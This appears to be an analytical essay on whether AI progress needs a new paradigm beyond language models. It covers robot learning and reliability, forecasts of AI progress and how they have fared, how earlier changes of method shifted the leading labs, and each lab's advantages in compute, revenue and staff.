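The robotics researcher Jun Jin, writing as jimchris, thinks all of this will fall short. In *Why General-Purpose Robots Cannot Be Pretrained*, an essay based on a May 2026 talk, Jin accepts that pretraining helps but argues that no fixed training set can cover a world in which handles get slippery, tools wear down and owners change their minds. A new topic still reaches a chatbot as the same kind of tokens, but a slightly different drawer handle can make a robot's familiar movement fail.

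Jin doesn't expect RL to solve this, because someone has to define success for each task, failed attempts can break things, and training for one customer's kitchen can damage skills learned in another's. A company that sends engineers to collect data and train a model for every customer also can't grow very fast. In Jin's view, robots will have to keep learning on the job, turning failures and corrections into reusable skills and forgetting what no longer helps.

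Jin also proposes a way to test for this. A robot would work through a continuous stream of changes without being told when a new task had begun. At each point, the evaluator would compare it with the best alternative available, such as a specialist controller or a human correction:

regret = average of (expected reward of best alternative − expected reward of robot's own choice)

Suppose the owner replaces the drawer handles, and the robot then opens four drawers in ten where a specialist controller would open nine. With a reward of 1 for each drawer opened, the regret is 0.5 per attempt. Regret should rise after each change and then fall. If the robot is learning from experience, regret should rise less and fall faster over the months. Nobody seems to have run such a test.

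GEN-1.5 appeared three months after Jin's talk and weakens the argument about cost. If five minutes of demonstrations can teach a robot a new task, a customer may not need a team of engineers. But it doesn't weaken the argument about growth, because a demonstration in GEN-1.5's context window doesn't change the model's weights. Fifty customers' demonstrations don't improve the robot for the fifty-first unless Generalist trains on them. Office agents have the same problem, so Jin's essay is a stronger case for continual learning than for a method specific to robots.

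### Twenty hours behind the wheel

Patel thinks the problem is data efficiency. In the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, he points out that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours. The hardware can therefore already do a lot of useful work, but it lacks software that learns as quickly as the operator. He estimates that millions of hours of demonstrations haven't been enough for complex, open-ended tasks.

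At 30 miles an hour, his comparison between self-driving cars and a teenager with 20 hours of practice works out to about 3 to 28 billion miles of driving. A 16-year-old has been awake for roughly 93,000 hours, and 1,000 to 10,000 times that is 93 million to 930 million hours. Tesla's customers have driven billions of miles with its driver-assistance software, so the range isn't absurd. But Tesla trains on selected clips rather than everything its cars record, and neither company publishes a total to check the range against.

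By the same arithmetic, GEN-1's half a million hours is only about five times a 16-year-old's waking life, while a language model trains on at least 50,000 times as much text as a person takes in. Robot developers have barely begun to use as much data, relative to human experience, as language-model developers do, so today's clumsy robot arms are weak evidence that the method has failed. A million workers each wearing a recorder for 2,000 hours a year would produce two billion hours of data annually, though it is unclear whether anyone would pay for that.

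Driving also shows that an inefficient method can succeed. Waymo's cars carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, though they didn't learn to drive as efficiently as teenagers do. Developing this one skill took well over a decade and billions of dollars.

### What robots do reliably in late 2026

Driverless taxis have the best safety evidence of any robot that works among the public. In a 2024 study of 25.3 million driverless miles, Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers. Waymo took part, but the comparison used real insurance claims. The study covers only the places where Waymo operates.

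Warehouse and factory robots are reliable at narrow, repetitive jobs. By November 2025, Agility Robotics' humanoid, Digit, had moved over 100,000 plastic containers at a Georgia warehouse run by the logistics company GXO. Physical Intelligence says its robots have made espresso for 13 hours straight and assembled boxes for real use in a factory. Generalist's robots packed blocks more than 1,800 times in a row without help. Chinese companies make most of the world's humanoids, but production figures don't show what the robots can do unattended.

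A 99% success rate can still be too low. At that rate, a robot that handles one box every 12 seconds will fail on about three boxes an hour, and someone has to be nearby to deal with them. Longer jobs are harder, because if each step of a 20-step chore succeeds 99% of the time, the whole chore will succeed only 82% of the time.

Robot models have done worse in independent tests than in company demonstrations, though the tests with clear results used older models in simulation. LIBERO is a popular set of simulated tasks on which many vision-language-action models (VLAs) score over 90%. In 2025, two groups of researchers changed the tasks slightly, in tests called LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus. Moving the camera or the robot's starting position cut success from 95% to below 30%. Some models made the same grasping movement after the researchers replaced the target with an irrelevant object, and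 many ignored the instruction entirely, apparently because they had memorised the tasks.

The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, organised by Stanford researchers, tested simulated robots on 50 long household chores. The winner scored 26%, with partial credit for unfinished chores. Robot models have improved a lot since then, and a system like GEN-1.5 might do much better. But no independent test has yet shown a robot that can spend a day doing housework in a home it has never seen.

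### Does robot data help with anything else?

The embodiment view can be right about general AI only if what a model learns from the physical world improves its reasoning elsewhere. Robots becoming good at housework wouldn't by itself prove LeCun right about intelligence, because physical data could make robots better at physical tasks without improving a model's mathematics or planning.

A lab could test whether a model learns more from action than from watching or reading by training three models with the same text and the same total compute. One would also get extra text, another would get video of people at work, and the last would get the same video with a record of every hand movement. The lab would then give all three problems that involve no robot, such as planning a project or finding a flaw in a bridge design. If the model with movement records beat the one with plain video, and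 the gap grew with more hours of data, learning from action would be adding something that watching doesn't. If both only matched the model with extra text, physical data would be no better than more text.

As of December 2026, no lab appears to have published such a result. The closest findings involve only physical tasks. In 2025 Xiaomi reported that training one model on both driving and robotics improved it at both. Most of the known benefit is in the other direction, from language models to robots, and developers try to preserve it. Physical Intelligence, for example, keeps web data in the training mix and prevents the action expert's training signal from changing the rest of the model.

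The mathematical proofs of 2026 also came from models without bodies, so a body isn't necessary for advanced abstract reasoning. Having a body might still help with the spatial judgements that Li found models bad at. Generalist believes physical experience will let all the knowledge on Wikipedia "finally make sense" to a machine. It has more suitable data for testing this than almost anyone, but its published experiments measure only how well robots handle objects.

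## Forecasts of a shift and how they have fared

According to AIwire's *Meta’s Chief AI Scientist Yann LeCun Questions the Longevity of Current GenAI* (2025), LeCun predicted in Davos in January 2025 that another AI revolution would come within three to five years. He said of language models that "nobody in their right mind would use them anymore" after that, at least as the central component of an AI system. Most other people who expect a new method have given wide ranges or no date.

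| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | Falls due |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | January 2025 | Something else replaces language models at the centre of AI systems | 2028 to 2030 |
| Silver and Sutton | April 2025 | Experience becomes "the dominant medium of improvement" | No date |
| Byrnes | June 2025 | A simpler, brain-like algorithm leads quickly to superintelligence | 2030 to 2050 |
| Sutskever | November 2025 | A new age of research starts in 2026 | Now |
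| Sutskever | November 2025 | Another hundredfold scaling would help but not transform AI | When someone does it |
| Sutskever | November 2025 | A system learns as well as a person | 2030 to 2045 |

Sutskever's forecast for 2026 is the only one whose date has arrived. It gave his Dwarkesh Podcast interview its title, "We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research". He was about half right. Investors put billions of dollars into companies looking for a new method, including his own, but the strongest models of 2026 came from labs that scaled up pretraining and RL.

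Sutskever's forecast about a hundredfold scaling is untested. Grok 4 was one of the largest training runs before the interview, and a hundred times its estimated compute would be 5 × 10²⁸ operations. No lab has announced a training run close to that size. Models have nevertheless gone from winning medals in school mathematics competitions to solving a Millennium Prize problem, apparently with much less than a hundredfold increase. Sutskever could reply that this progress came from research, and his forecast would be hard to disprove because "transform" has no agreed meaning.

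Silver and Sutton's forecast that learning from experience will become dominant has no date, so it can't be proven wrong, but it may already be partly right. Among open reasoning models, roughly half of recent progress came from outside pretraining. Some of that half came from distillation and other methods that don't involve learning from experience, so learning from experience is not yet dominant.

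LeCun predicted that another approach would replace language models by January 2030. Every frontier lab still builds around a language model, and if a replacement is going to take over in three years, somebody should be showing strong early results about now. In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he made his other well-known prediction, that nobody will reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs". This could remain true whatever happens, because the labs have done more than scale LLMs since they added RL in 2024.

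People who expect the present methods to last have also made forecasts. In March 2025 the writer Benjamin Todd predicted that pretraining, RL, giving models more computation when they answer, and building software around them so they can act as agents would all keep working through 2028. So far they have. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, argued in 2025 that continual learning was "a systems problem rather than a learning problem" and predicted that models would manage their context better in 2026. That was a modest prediction, and agents do now keep useful notes.

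### Surveys and forecasting questions

The best-known survey on method is in the 2025 panel report of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. Of 475 respondents, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general AI. It isn't clear exactly what they were rejecting, because respondents may have differed on whether "current approaches" included RL-trained reasoning models, the first of which were only six months old when the report came out.

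AI researchers have also forecast poorly on a related question. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top conferences. Their median estimate was that AI would solve an open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054, but it happened in 2026. Many of them presumably thought it would take methods not yet invented. Their error is a reason to give the AAAI result less weight, although researchers could be wrong about mathematics and right about general AI.

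Forecasting sites such as Metaculus and Manifold could in principle do better, because their questions have rules for deciding who was right. But whether the first general AI counts as a language model may depend on the details of those rules. Suppose that system starts from a pretrained text model, uses most of its training compute for RL, and reasons in internal numbers instead of words. Reasonable people would disagree about whether it is still a language model.

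Forecasts about what a system does are easier to score. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), for example, forecasts that after a month of customer work, an agent will halve its failure rate on new tasks without a model upgrade. An agent that failed 20% of new tasks in its first week would have to fail no more than 10% a month later. Such an improvement would be strong evidence that continual learning works in practice, but it wouldn't show that learning requires a new paradigm, because the agent might have improved entirely by keeping notes.

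### When AI arrives and how it gets there

A forecast that powerful AI will come soon can include a shift to a new paradigm, though people often read it as support for today's methods. Suppose someone gives a 60% chance of superintelligence by 2030, and thinks that in half of those cases somebody will have found a new paradigm first. That person gives a 30% chance to superintelligence by 2030 through a new paradigm and 30% through the present one. Evidence that AI is speeding up research might raise the total to 80%, and the even split could stay the same.

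LeCun's forecast of a revolution in three to five years is optimistic. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, has some of the earliest dates and also predicts changes in method. In early 2027, its fictional leading company has a model that never stops training and another that reasons partly in internal numbers. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this estimate to about 75%. That grade mostly concerns speed. The dates for the scenario's predictions about method are only now arriving.

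Patel's views show the difference most clearly, because he changed his mind about the date but not much about the method. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he argued that general AI wasn't close because models couldn't learn on the job. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) said he was confused by people who expected powerful AI soon and were also enthusiastic about scaling up RL. If a human-like learner were close, he wrote, "this whole approach of training on verifiable outcomes is doomed".

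Eleven months later, Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. He still thinks models lack basic learning abilities. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. He now thinks a model with those weaknesses could be very good at AI research, and that its research would produce the missing abilities.

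### How 2026 changed people's forecasts

Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in October, including his own, and found that nearly everyone had expected too little progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, did worst, along with the general public. AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. According to Todd, assuming 6 to 18 months whenever company leaders said six would have worked pretty well.

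| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

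Most people's forecasts for the two tests missed by more than Todd's. He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he wasn't sure that the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so he often forecast a result halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also didn't fully appreciate that after a test score rises from 2% to 4%, the next equal step is another doubling, to 8%, rather than another two points. He may have been too optimistic about revenue, but he was right that AI would have no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

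Forecasters outside AI research did no better on mathematics. In 2022, a group of superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. AI forecasters now match the best people on ordinary questions, so they apparently share the human tendency to underestimate AI progress.

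Mathematics was the main reason Patel changed his view. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he argues that AI research suits today's models even better than mathematics does, because mathematicians want new concepts and theories, while an AI lab mainly wants to know whether a change makes training more efficient, which it can measure. He also thinks a lot of progress in AI comes from combining known ideas. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher he knows, believes people could have invented the transformer two years earlier from existing ideas.

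One reader objected that choosing what to measure is most of the work. Patel replied with tests that don't depend on any particular method, such as how quickly a system masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether one trained only on text written before 1700 could work out general relativity. Models that did better on these tests would be better learners, so the tests are sensible targets in a search for a new paradigm. However, they are much slower and more expensive to run than a proof checker.

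In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if the labs don't slow down. He thinks people could have very little chance of competing with or controlling a system even if it was trained entirely inside a data centre. If he's right, embodied learning might still be necessary for good robots but not for superintelligence.

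The *AI 2027* team also shortened its timelines in response to METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that AI would outperform the best human AI researchers before 2029. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all think this will probably happen in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

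### Who is still sceptical

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, first endorsed METR's findings and then reconsidered. The findings concern AI research, but people who expect slower progress usually say the hard part is getting from a superhuman AI researcher to a system that is good at everything else. That step may require data from many other kinds of work, which a faster researcher can't produce through computation alone.

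Tadepalli also doubts that AI explains most of Anthropic's acceleration. Labs run more experiments when they have more chips, and METR didn't rule this out as a major cause. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt, doubling the usual growth in computing power for experiments speeds up progress by a factor of 1.24. Anthropic staff reported in informal polls that AI made them up to 12 times faster. But when OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the latest models, their answers implied a factor of only 1.3, by Tadepalli's calculation, which would speed up overall progress by 10% to 12%. Together, the two effects multiply to roughly 1.4, well below METR's main estimate of 2 but the same as its estimate when it included other companies' models.

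The writer Ramez Naam raises a different objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), which compares the length of tasks that AI can finish on benchmarks with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, benchmark trends imply tasks 33 times as long as those AI handles in OpenAI's own work, and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Real research is messier than a benchmark, and experience-based learning is supposed to help with that messiness.

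Some sceptics are fairly close to the people they disagree with. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would rapidly improve itself past every human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), the philosopher Dan Williams is sceptical partly because changes this fast and large have almost never happened. But he thinks the best sceptical arguments dispute how fast and how much AI will change the world, not the general direction.

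### What language models were never supposed to do

In talks in 2023, LeCun argued that language models were bound to fail at long answers. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability:

chance of a correct answer = (1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of one in a thousand per token, a 10,000-token answer would be right about once in 22,000 attempts. Yet reasoning models routinely write answers that long and get them right. This calculation assumes that a model can never recover from a mistake, but reinforcement learning has taught models to notice their errors and go back.

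Several other claims have failed in the same way. Two years ago, Patel asked why models that knew so much never connected ideas from different fields to make a discovery. They now do so routinely in mathematics. According to Todd, when Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt predicted this kind of progress in July 2025, the psychologist Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". LeCun has narrowed his criticism. In January 2025 he said language models couldn't reason. He later said in a talk in Seoul that they do very well at programming and mathematics, and criticized their grasp of the real world instead (IT之家, *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, October 2026).

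The claims that still stand are mostly about how models learn and what they can do physically. No AI learns to drive as quickly as a teenager, no robot can take over the housework in an unfamiliar home, and no released model gets steadily better at one person's job the way an employee does. Toby Ord adds that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful new questions in mathematics or open new fields of it. Patel answers that models solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability.

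None of this shows that language models will never do these things. Even Erdil, whose median is 2040, expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

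## What earlier changes of method did to the leaders

Today's frontier labs may keep their position even if a new method arrives. AI has gone through three large changes of method since 2012, and they affected the leading companies quite differently.

| Change | Who found it | Who gained most | How long rivals took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning | University of Toronto, 2012 | Google | Most image-recognition teams switched within a year |
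| Transformer | Google, June 2017 | OpenAI | Google needed two years after GPT-4 to take the lead |
| Reasoning models | OpenAI, September 2024 | OpenAI, for about six months | DeepSeek followed in four months |

### Skills that a new method keeps or destroys

In 1986, Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson distinguished major technical changes that build on established firms' skills, which strengthen the leaders, from those that require new skills, which give newcomers a chance. Evidence from airlines, cement and minicomputers supported the theory, according to AcaWiki's summary of their paper, *Technological discontinuities and organizational environments*. But the airline industry had seen no changes that made existing skills obsolete, so that part of the theory couldn't be tested there.

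A change that looks minor can also ruin a leader. *Architectural Innovation* (Henderson and Clark, 1990) describes products whose parts stay much the same while the way they fit together changes. A company that makes ceiling fans understands blades and motors, but in a portable fan the motor sits in the room next to the blades, so its size and weight start to matter. The company's engineers have built their habits around the old design, including which teams talk to each other, and may not notice which habits no longer apply.

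The main example is the aligner, a machine that prints patterns on computer chips by shining light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer. Early aligners pressed the mask against the wafer, which could damage the mask. Kasper Instruments sold about half of these machines in 1973, and that year it introduced the first one that could also hold the mask slightly above the wafer. Printing with a gap requires the machine to keep the mask at exactly the right height and parallel to the wafer, which depends on how the gap mechanism works with the other parts. Kasper's customers rarely used the feature. Canon's machine had the same components but worked much better, and Canon took 67% of sales of this type to Kasper's 8%. Kasper left the industry in 1981. Aligners went through four changes like this, and a newcomer took the lead each time, although the established firms had nearly always invested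 heavily in the new design.

The best technology isn't always enough either. EMI invented the CAT scanner but lost the market to General Electric, which hospitals already trusted for quality and service. Rothaermel and Hill's *Technological Discontinuities and Complementary Assets* (2005) studied four industries over 26 years and found broad support for the idea that established firms can benefit even from a change that makes their skills obsolete, as long as newcomers need something they can't easily buy, such as General Electric's reputation. If newcomers can buy everything they need, the established firms tend to decline.

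### Deep learning: from Toronto to Google

Until 2012, most image recognition researchers chose by hand which features a program should look for, such as edges and textures. At the University of Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and their professor, Geoffrey Hinton, built AlexNet, a neural network that learned its own features from 1.2 million labelled photographs. In the 2012 ImageNet competition, AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label about 85% of the time, compared with 74% for the runner-up. Much of what other teams knew about designing features stopped being useful.

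The Chinese company Baidu offered Hinton $12 million for the work. Hinton instead formed a company with the two students and auctioned it by email from a hotel at Lake Tahoe, as the journalist Cade Metz recounts. The bidders were Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind, then a two-year-old start-up. Google won and paid $44 million, according to The New Yorker's *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He’s Built*. The sale became public in March 2013, about five months after the competition.

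Google could offer computing power as well as money. Peter Norvig, one of its research directors, told MIT Technology Review for *Is Google Cornering the Market on Deep Learning?* (2014) that the company had asked Hinton, "Would you like to run models that are 100 times bigger than anyone else's?" Google already had a neural-network group under the engineer Jeff Dean, so it didn't have to learn the method from scratch. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, estimated that there were only about 50 experts in the world and that DeepMind employed about a dozen of them. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, reportedly for more than $400 million.

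But the Toronto team had published its method, so the companies that lost the auction could still use it. Most entrants in the next ImageNet competition had switched to deep networks. Google's entry won in 2014, and Microsoft's won in 2015.

### The transformer: from Google to OpenAI

Eight Google researchers published the transformer in June 2017. OpenAI, then a small non-profit lab, used it for the first GPT model a year later and kept building larger ones. OpenAI took a clear public lead with ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023.

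Google fell behind even though it had the transformer's inventors, its own AI chips and some of the world's largest data centres. In Stanford eCorner's *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025), a public talk, co-founder Sergey Brin said this was because the company didn't take the transformer seriously enough to invest in scaling it up, and was "too scared" to release a chatbot because chatbots "say dumb things". He called OpenAI's decision to go ahead "a super smart insight" and noted that former Google staff such as Sutskever had been part of it.

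The American electronics company RCA made a similar mistake in the 1950s. Its engineers built a portable transistor radio, but RCA saw little reason to pursue it. Sony entered the American market with small transistor radios, which it made for years with technology licensed from RCA.

OpenAI learned the method from published research but still needed a great deal of computing power. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and provided much of that power. Google therefore lost its lead to a start-up that depended on another very large company. Advisor Perspectives (2023) reported that by July 2023 all eight of the method's inventors had also left Google, and that the start-ups they had founded were worth about $4.1 billion.

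Google's recovery was slow. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, while Google's best model two months later scored 115. Google first passed GPT-4's score in May 2024, with Gemini 1.5 Pro, and first led the field in March 2025, with Gemini 2.5 Pro. It led again that November with Gemini 3 Pro, and OpenAI declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI retook the lead 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro's release.

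Brin thinks Google's long investment in chips, data centres and neural-network research helped it recover. A company without them might never have caught up.

### Reasoning models: a secret that lasted four months

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. It didn't publish the training method, and it showed users only summaries of the models' reasoning. DeepSeek still released its own reasoning model, R1, just over four months later, on 20 January 2025. R1 beat o1-preview on Epoch AI's index and scored three points below the full version of o1, which was five weeks old. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023.

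Anthropic came within a point of OpenAI's o1 in February 2025, and Google passed o1 at the end of March. Sixteen days later, in April, OpenAI regained the lead with o3.

DeepSeek could move this fast because it already had most of what it needed. R1 has the same network design as V3, a language model DeepSeek released in December. DeepSeek had also published a suitable RL method seven months before o1 appeared. OpenAI's announcement then gave every lab good reason to believe large-scale RL would work.

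The extra training was cheap. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* put it at $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model. Those figures leave out earlier research and failed experiments. But CTV News noted that OpenAI's Sam Altman had said in 2023 that training its foundation models cost "much more" than $100 million. DeepSeek then made copying easier by publishing its method, releasing R1's weights and using R1 to train six smaller models based on Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen.

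In Tushman and Anderson's terms, reasoning models built on skills that the leading labs already had. OpenAI's unpublished method spread much faster than Google's published one, so publication can't be the main factor in how long a lead lasts. Rivals seem to follow quickly when they are convinced that the method works and have everything else they need to use it. In 2017 Google had everything it needed to build ChatGPT but wasn't willing to bet on it.

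### Would the next change be similar?

All three changes were additions to the existing paradigm by the earlier test, because the models still depended on human-made data. A lab could lose much more than Google did if its pretraining data and skills suddenly became worthless, but that hasn't happened to a frontier lab in recent AI history.

Three cases are also too few to give a useful probability. The group that found the method became the leading developer in only one of them, reasoning models. If the three were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for how often that happens would run from about 1% to 91%. But they aren't a random sample, because people remember the methods that worked.

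The ranking often changes without a new method. Between March 2025 and June 2026, the company at the top of Epoch's index changed five times, though the gaps were often within the margin of error. So if a different company leads a year after the next big discovery, the discovery may not be the reason.

Training costs have risen too. AlexNet ran on two graphics chips, so two students and their professor could prove that it worked. By Epoch AI's estimates, training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and Grok 4 took 125 times as many. A university group that found a better method today could probably show on small models that it worked, but would need a rich backer to compete at the frontier. This favours the large companies unless the new method is very cheap to scale up.

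Labs also share less than they used to. Google described the transformer in full, while OpenAI withheld even the size of GPT-4. OpenAI's secrecy about its reasoning models delayed rivals by only a few months, but they could guess roughly what it had done. They might take much longer to work out a method that uses unfamiliar components.

A delay also sets a lab back further now. At the recent pace of 14 points a year on Epoch's index, a lab six months late would be 7 points behind. A lab two years late, as Google was after GPT-4, would be 28 points behind, about the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. If AI is speeding up its own development, even a short delay could be hard to make up.

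### Buying, funding and copying newcomers

The leaders could perhaps buy whoever discovers the next method instead of discovering it themselves. Rothaermel and Hill argue that buying a newcomer matters most when it can get everything else it needs on the open market. Such a newcomer has little reason to accept a partnership, so the established firm has to buy the whole company. An AI start-up with enough money can rent computing power. It has no similar way to get Google's billions of users, but it may not need them until it has a product to sell.

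Google has used this defence more than anyone, with mixed results. DeepMind became the centre of its AI research. In 2024 Google paid a reported $2.7 billion, about 60 times what it paid for Hinton's company, to license technology from the chatbot company Character.ai. The deal brought back Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, but he left for OpenAI in June 2026. Days later John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for DeepMind's protein-folding program AlphaFold, announced a move to Anthropic. *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Alphabet's shares fell by more than 5%, and that current and former staff described DeepMind as bureaucratic and averse to risk. Shazeer had made the same complaint before he first left Google.

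Newcomers can also refuse to sell, as Safe Superintelligence did when Meta tried to buy it. Meta hired one of its founders but did not acquire the company's method.

Copying has worked well so far because the leading labs have similar skills. It might work less well if a change of method made those skills obsolete. Rebecca Henderson's later study of the aligner industry found that established firms invested heavily in new designs but got less out of them than newcomers did, according to AcaWiki's *Underinvestment and incompetence as responses to radical innovation*. *From Old Competence Destruction to New Competence Access*, a study of cancer-drug research, argues that the outcome depends on whether firms can get the new skills as well as on how many of their old ones become obsolete. Frontier labs should be better at getting new skills than Kasper was, because they already employ experts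 in RL, video and robotics, and researchers who change jobs can bring new ways of working with them.

Several large companies now invest in newcomers, which costs less than buying them. Google and Nvidia have both invested in Ineffable Intelligence and Safe Superintelligence. If either start-up finds a better method, its investors should profit, but a minority stake doesn't normally give an investor's own researchers the method. Google's shareholders could therefore profit greatly from Ineffable Intelligence's success while Google DeepMind fell behind.

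## Who would gain under each kind of shift

How much a new method would help its discoverer depends on what else the method needs. Today's leading labs have computing power, money, skilled staff, training data, users, and AI systems that help with research.

### What the leaders have

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five American developers were using in December 2025. OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta 1 million and SpaceX's AI division 615,000. DeepMind's figure could be from 1 million to 2.5 million, so it may have been ahead of OpenAI. These numbers have probably grown a lot since. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in 2025, and it committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple the year before.

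OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Google owns about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world's total by Epoch AI's estimate, and DeepMind was using about a third of them. If a new method suddenly needed far more compute, Google could move chips to DeepMind from its other products or stop renting some of them to rivals.

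OpenAI's quarterly revenue first reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and the company was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026). Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time it filed to go public in October, and it had $131 billion on hand (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). The same filing showed a net loss of $80.7 billion (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, 2026), which Mowshowitz attributes to the rising value of notes that convert into shares, not to spending.

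The other advantages are harder to measure, though pay gives some idea of the competition for staff. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, around twice what DeepSeek pays even after adjusting for living costs. Labs don't disclose how much they spend on expert examples and practice environments, but the companies that supply them earn billions of dollars a year. OpenAI has around a billion users, and its *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) reported more than 9 million paying business users in February.

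Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August, which is the best public figure on AI that helps with research. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this.

### What each shift would reward

| What happens | Gains value | Loses value | Who benefits most |
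|---|---|---|---|
| The present recipe continues | Compute, money, practice environments, AI research help | Very little | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind |
| Systems learn from experience in software | Compute, simulators, live users | Stored text, expert examples | The same labs, and companies whose products show whether the AI succeeded |
| Systems need a body | Physical recordings, robots, factories, rights to sensor data | Text, coding environments | Google, Tesla and robot start-ups with rich backers |
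| Someone finds a far more data-efficient algorithm | The idea and the ability to keep it secret, then compute | Stored text, expert examples, practice environments | The discoverer at first, then probably whoever has the most compute |

### If the present recipe continues

The leading labs do best if nothing changes, because their advantages reinforce each other. Users bring in revenue, which pays for the compute the labs use to run experiments that improve the next model.

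Epoch AI argues that compute is the most important factor in who can compete at the frontier. A lab with few chips has a strong reason to look for efficient methods, and it can take risks that would be too expensive in a giant training run. But testing whether an idea works at scale takes a lot of compute, and some ideas, including the transformer, save more compute in larger runs. Scaling laws and reasoning models came from labs with plenty of chips.

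Still, the leaders aren't far ahead of models that anyone can download. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several estimates of the gap. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) adds one based on METR's data, and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) gives the latest.

| What the estimate measures | Date | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| General capability (Epoch AI) | October 2025 | About 3 months |
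| General capability (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 months, or 8 points |
| Length of task a model can finish (Mozilla) | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Cybersecurity (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| General capability (Raschka) | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |

Raschka used an index from Artificial Analysis, so that figure isn't directly comparable with Epoch AI's. It also depends on the day it's measured. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. No better open model came out in the next 29 days, so the gap grew to 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

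Benchmarks may make open models look closer to the leading closed models than they are. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that when Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, the open ones struggled even with well-defined jobs such as coding and data analysis. The leading labs may also have better models they haven't released.

### Does distillation explain the short gap?

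In his Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel explains the gap by what rivals can copy. Anyone can query a public model and train their own on its answers, which passes on much of the effect of its expensive data but doesn't reveal training tricks or small improvements to the network. Patel argues that if those tricks were driving progress, rivals would find it harder to catch up than they do.

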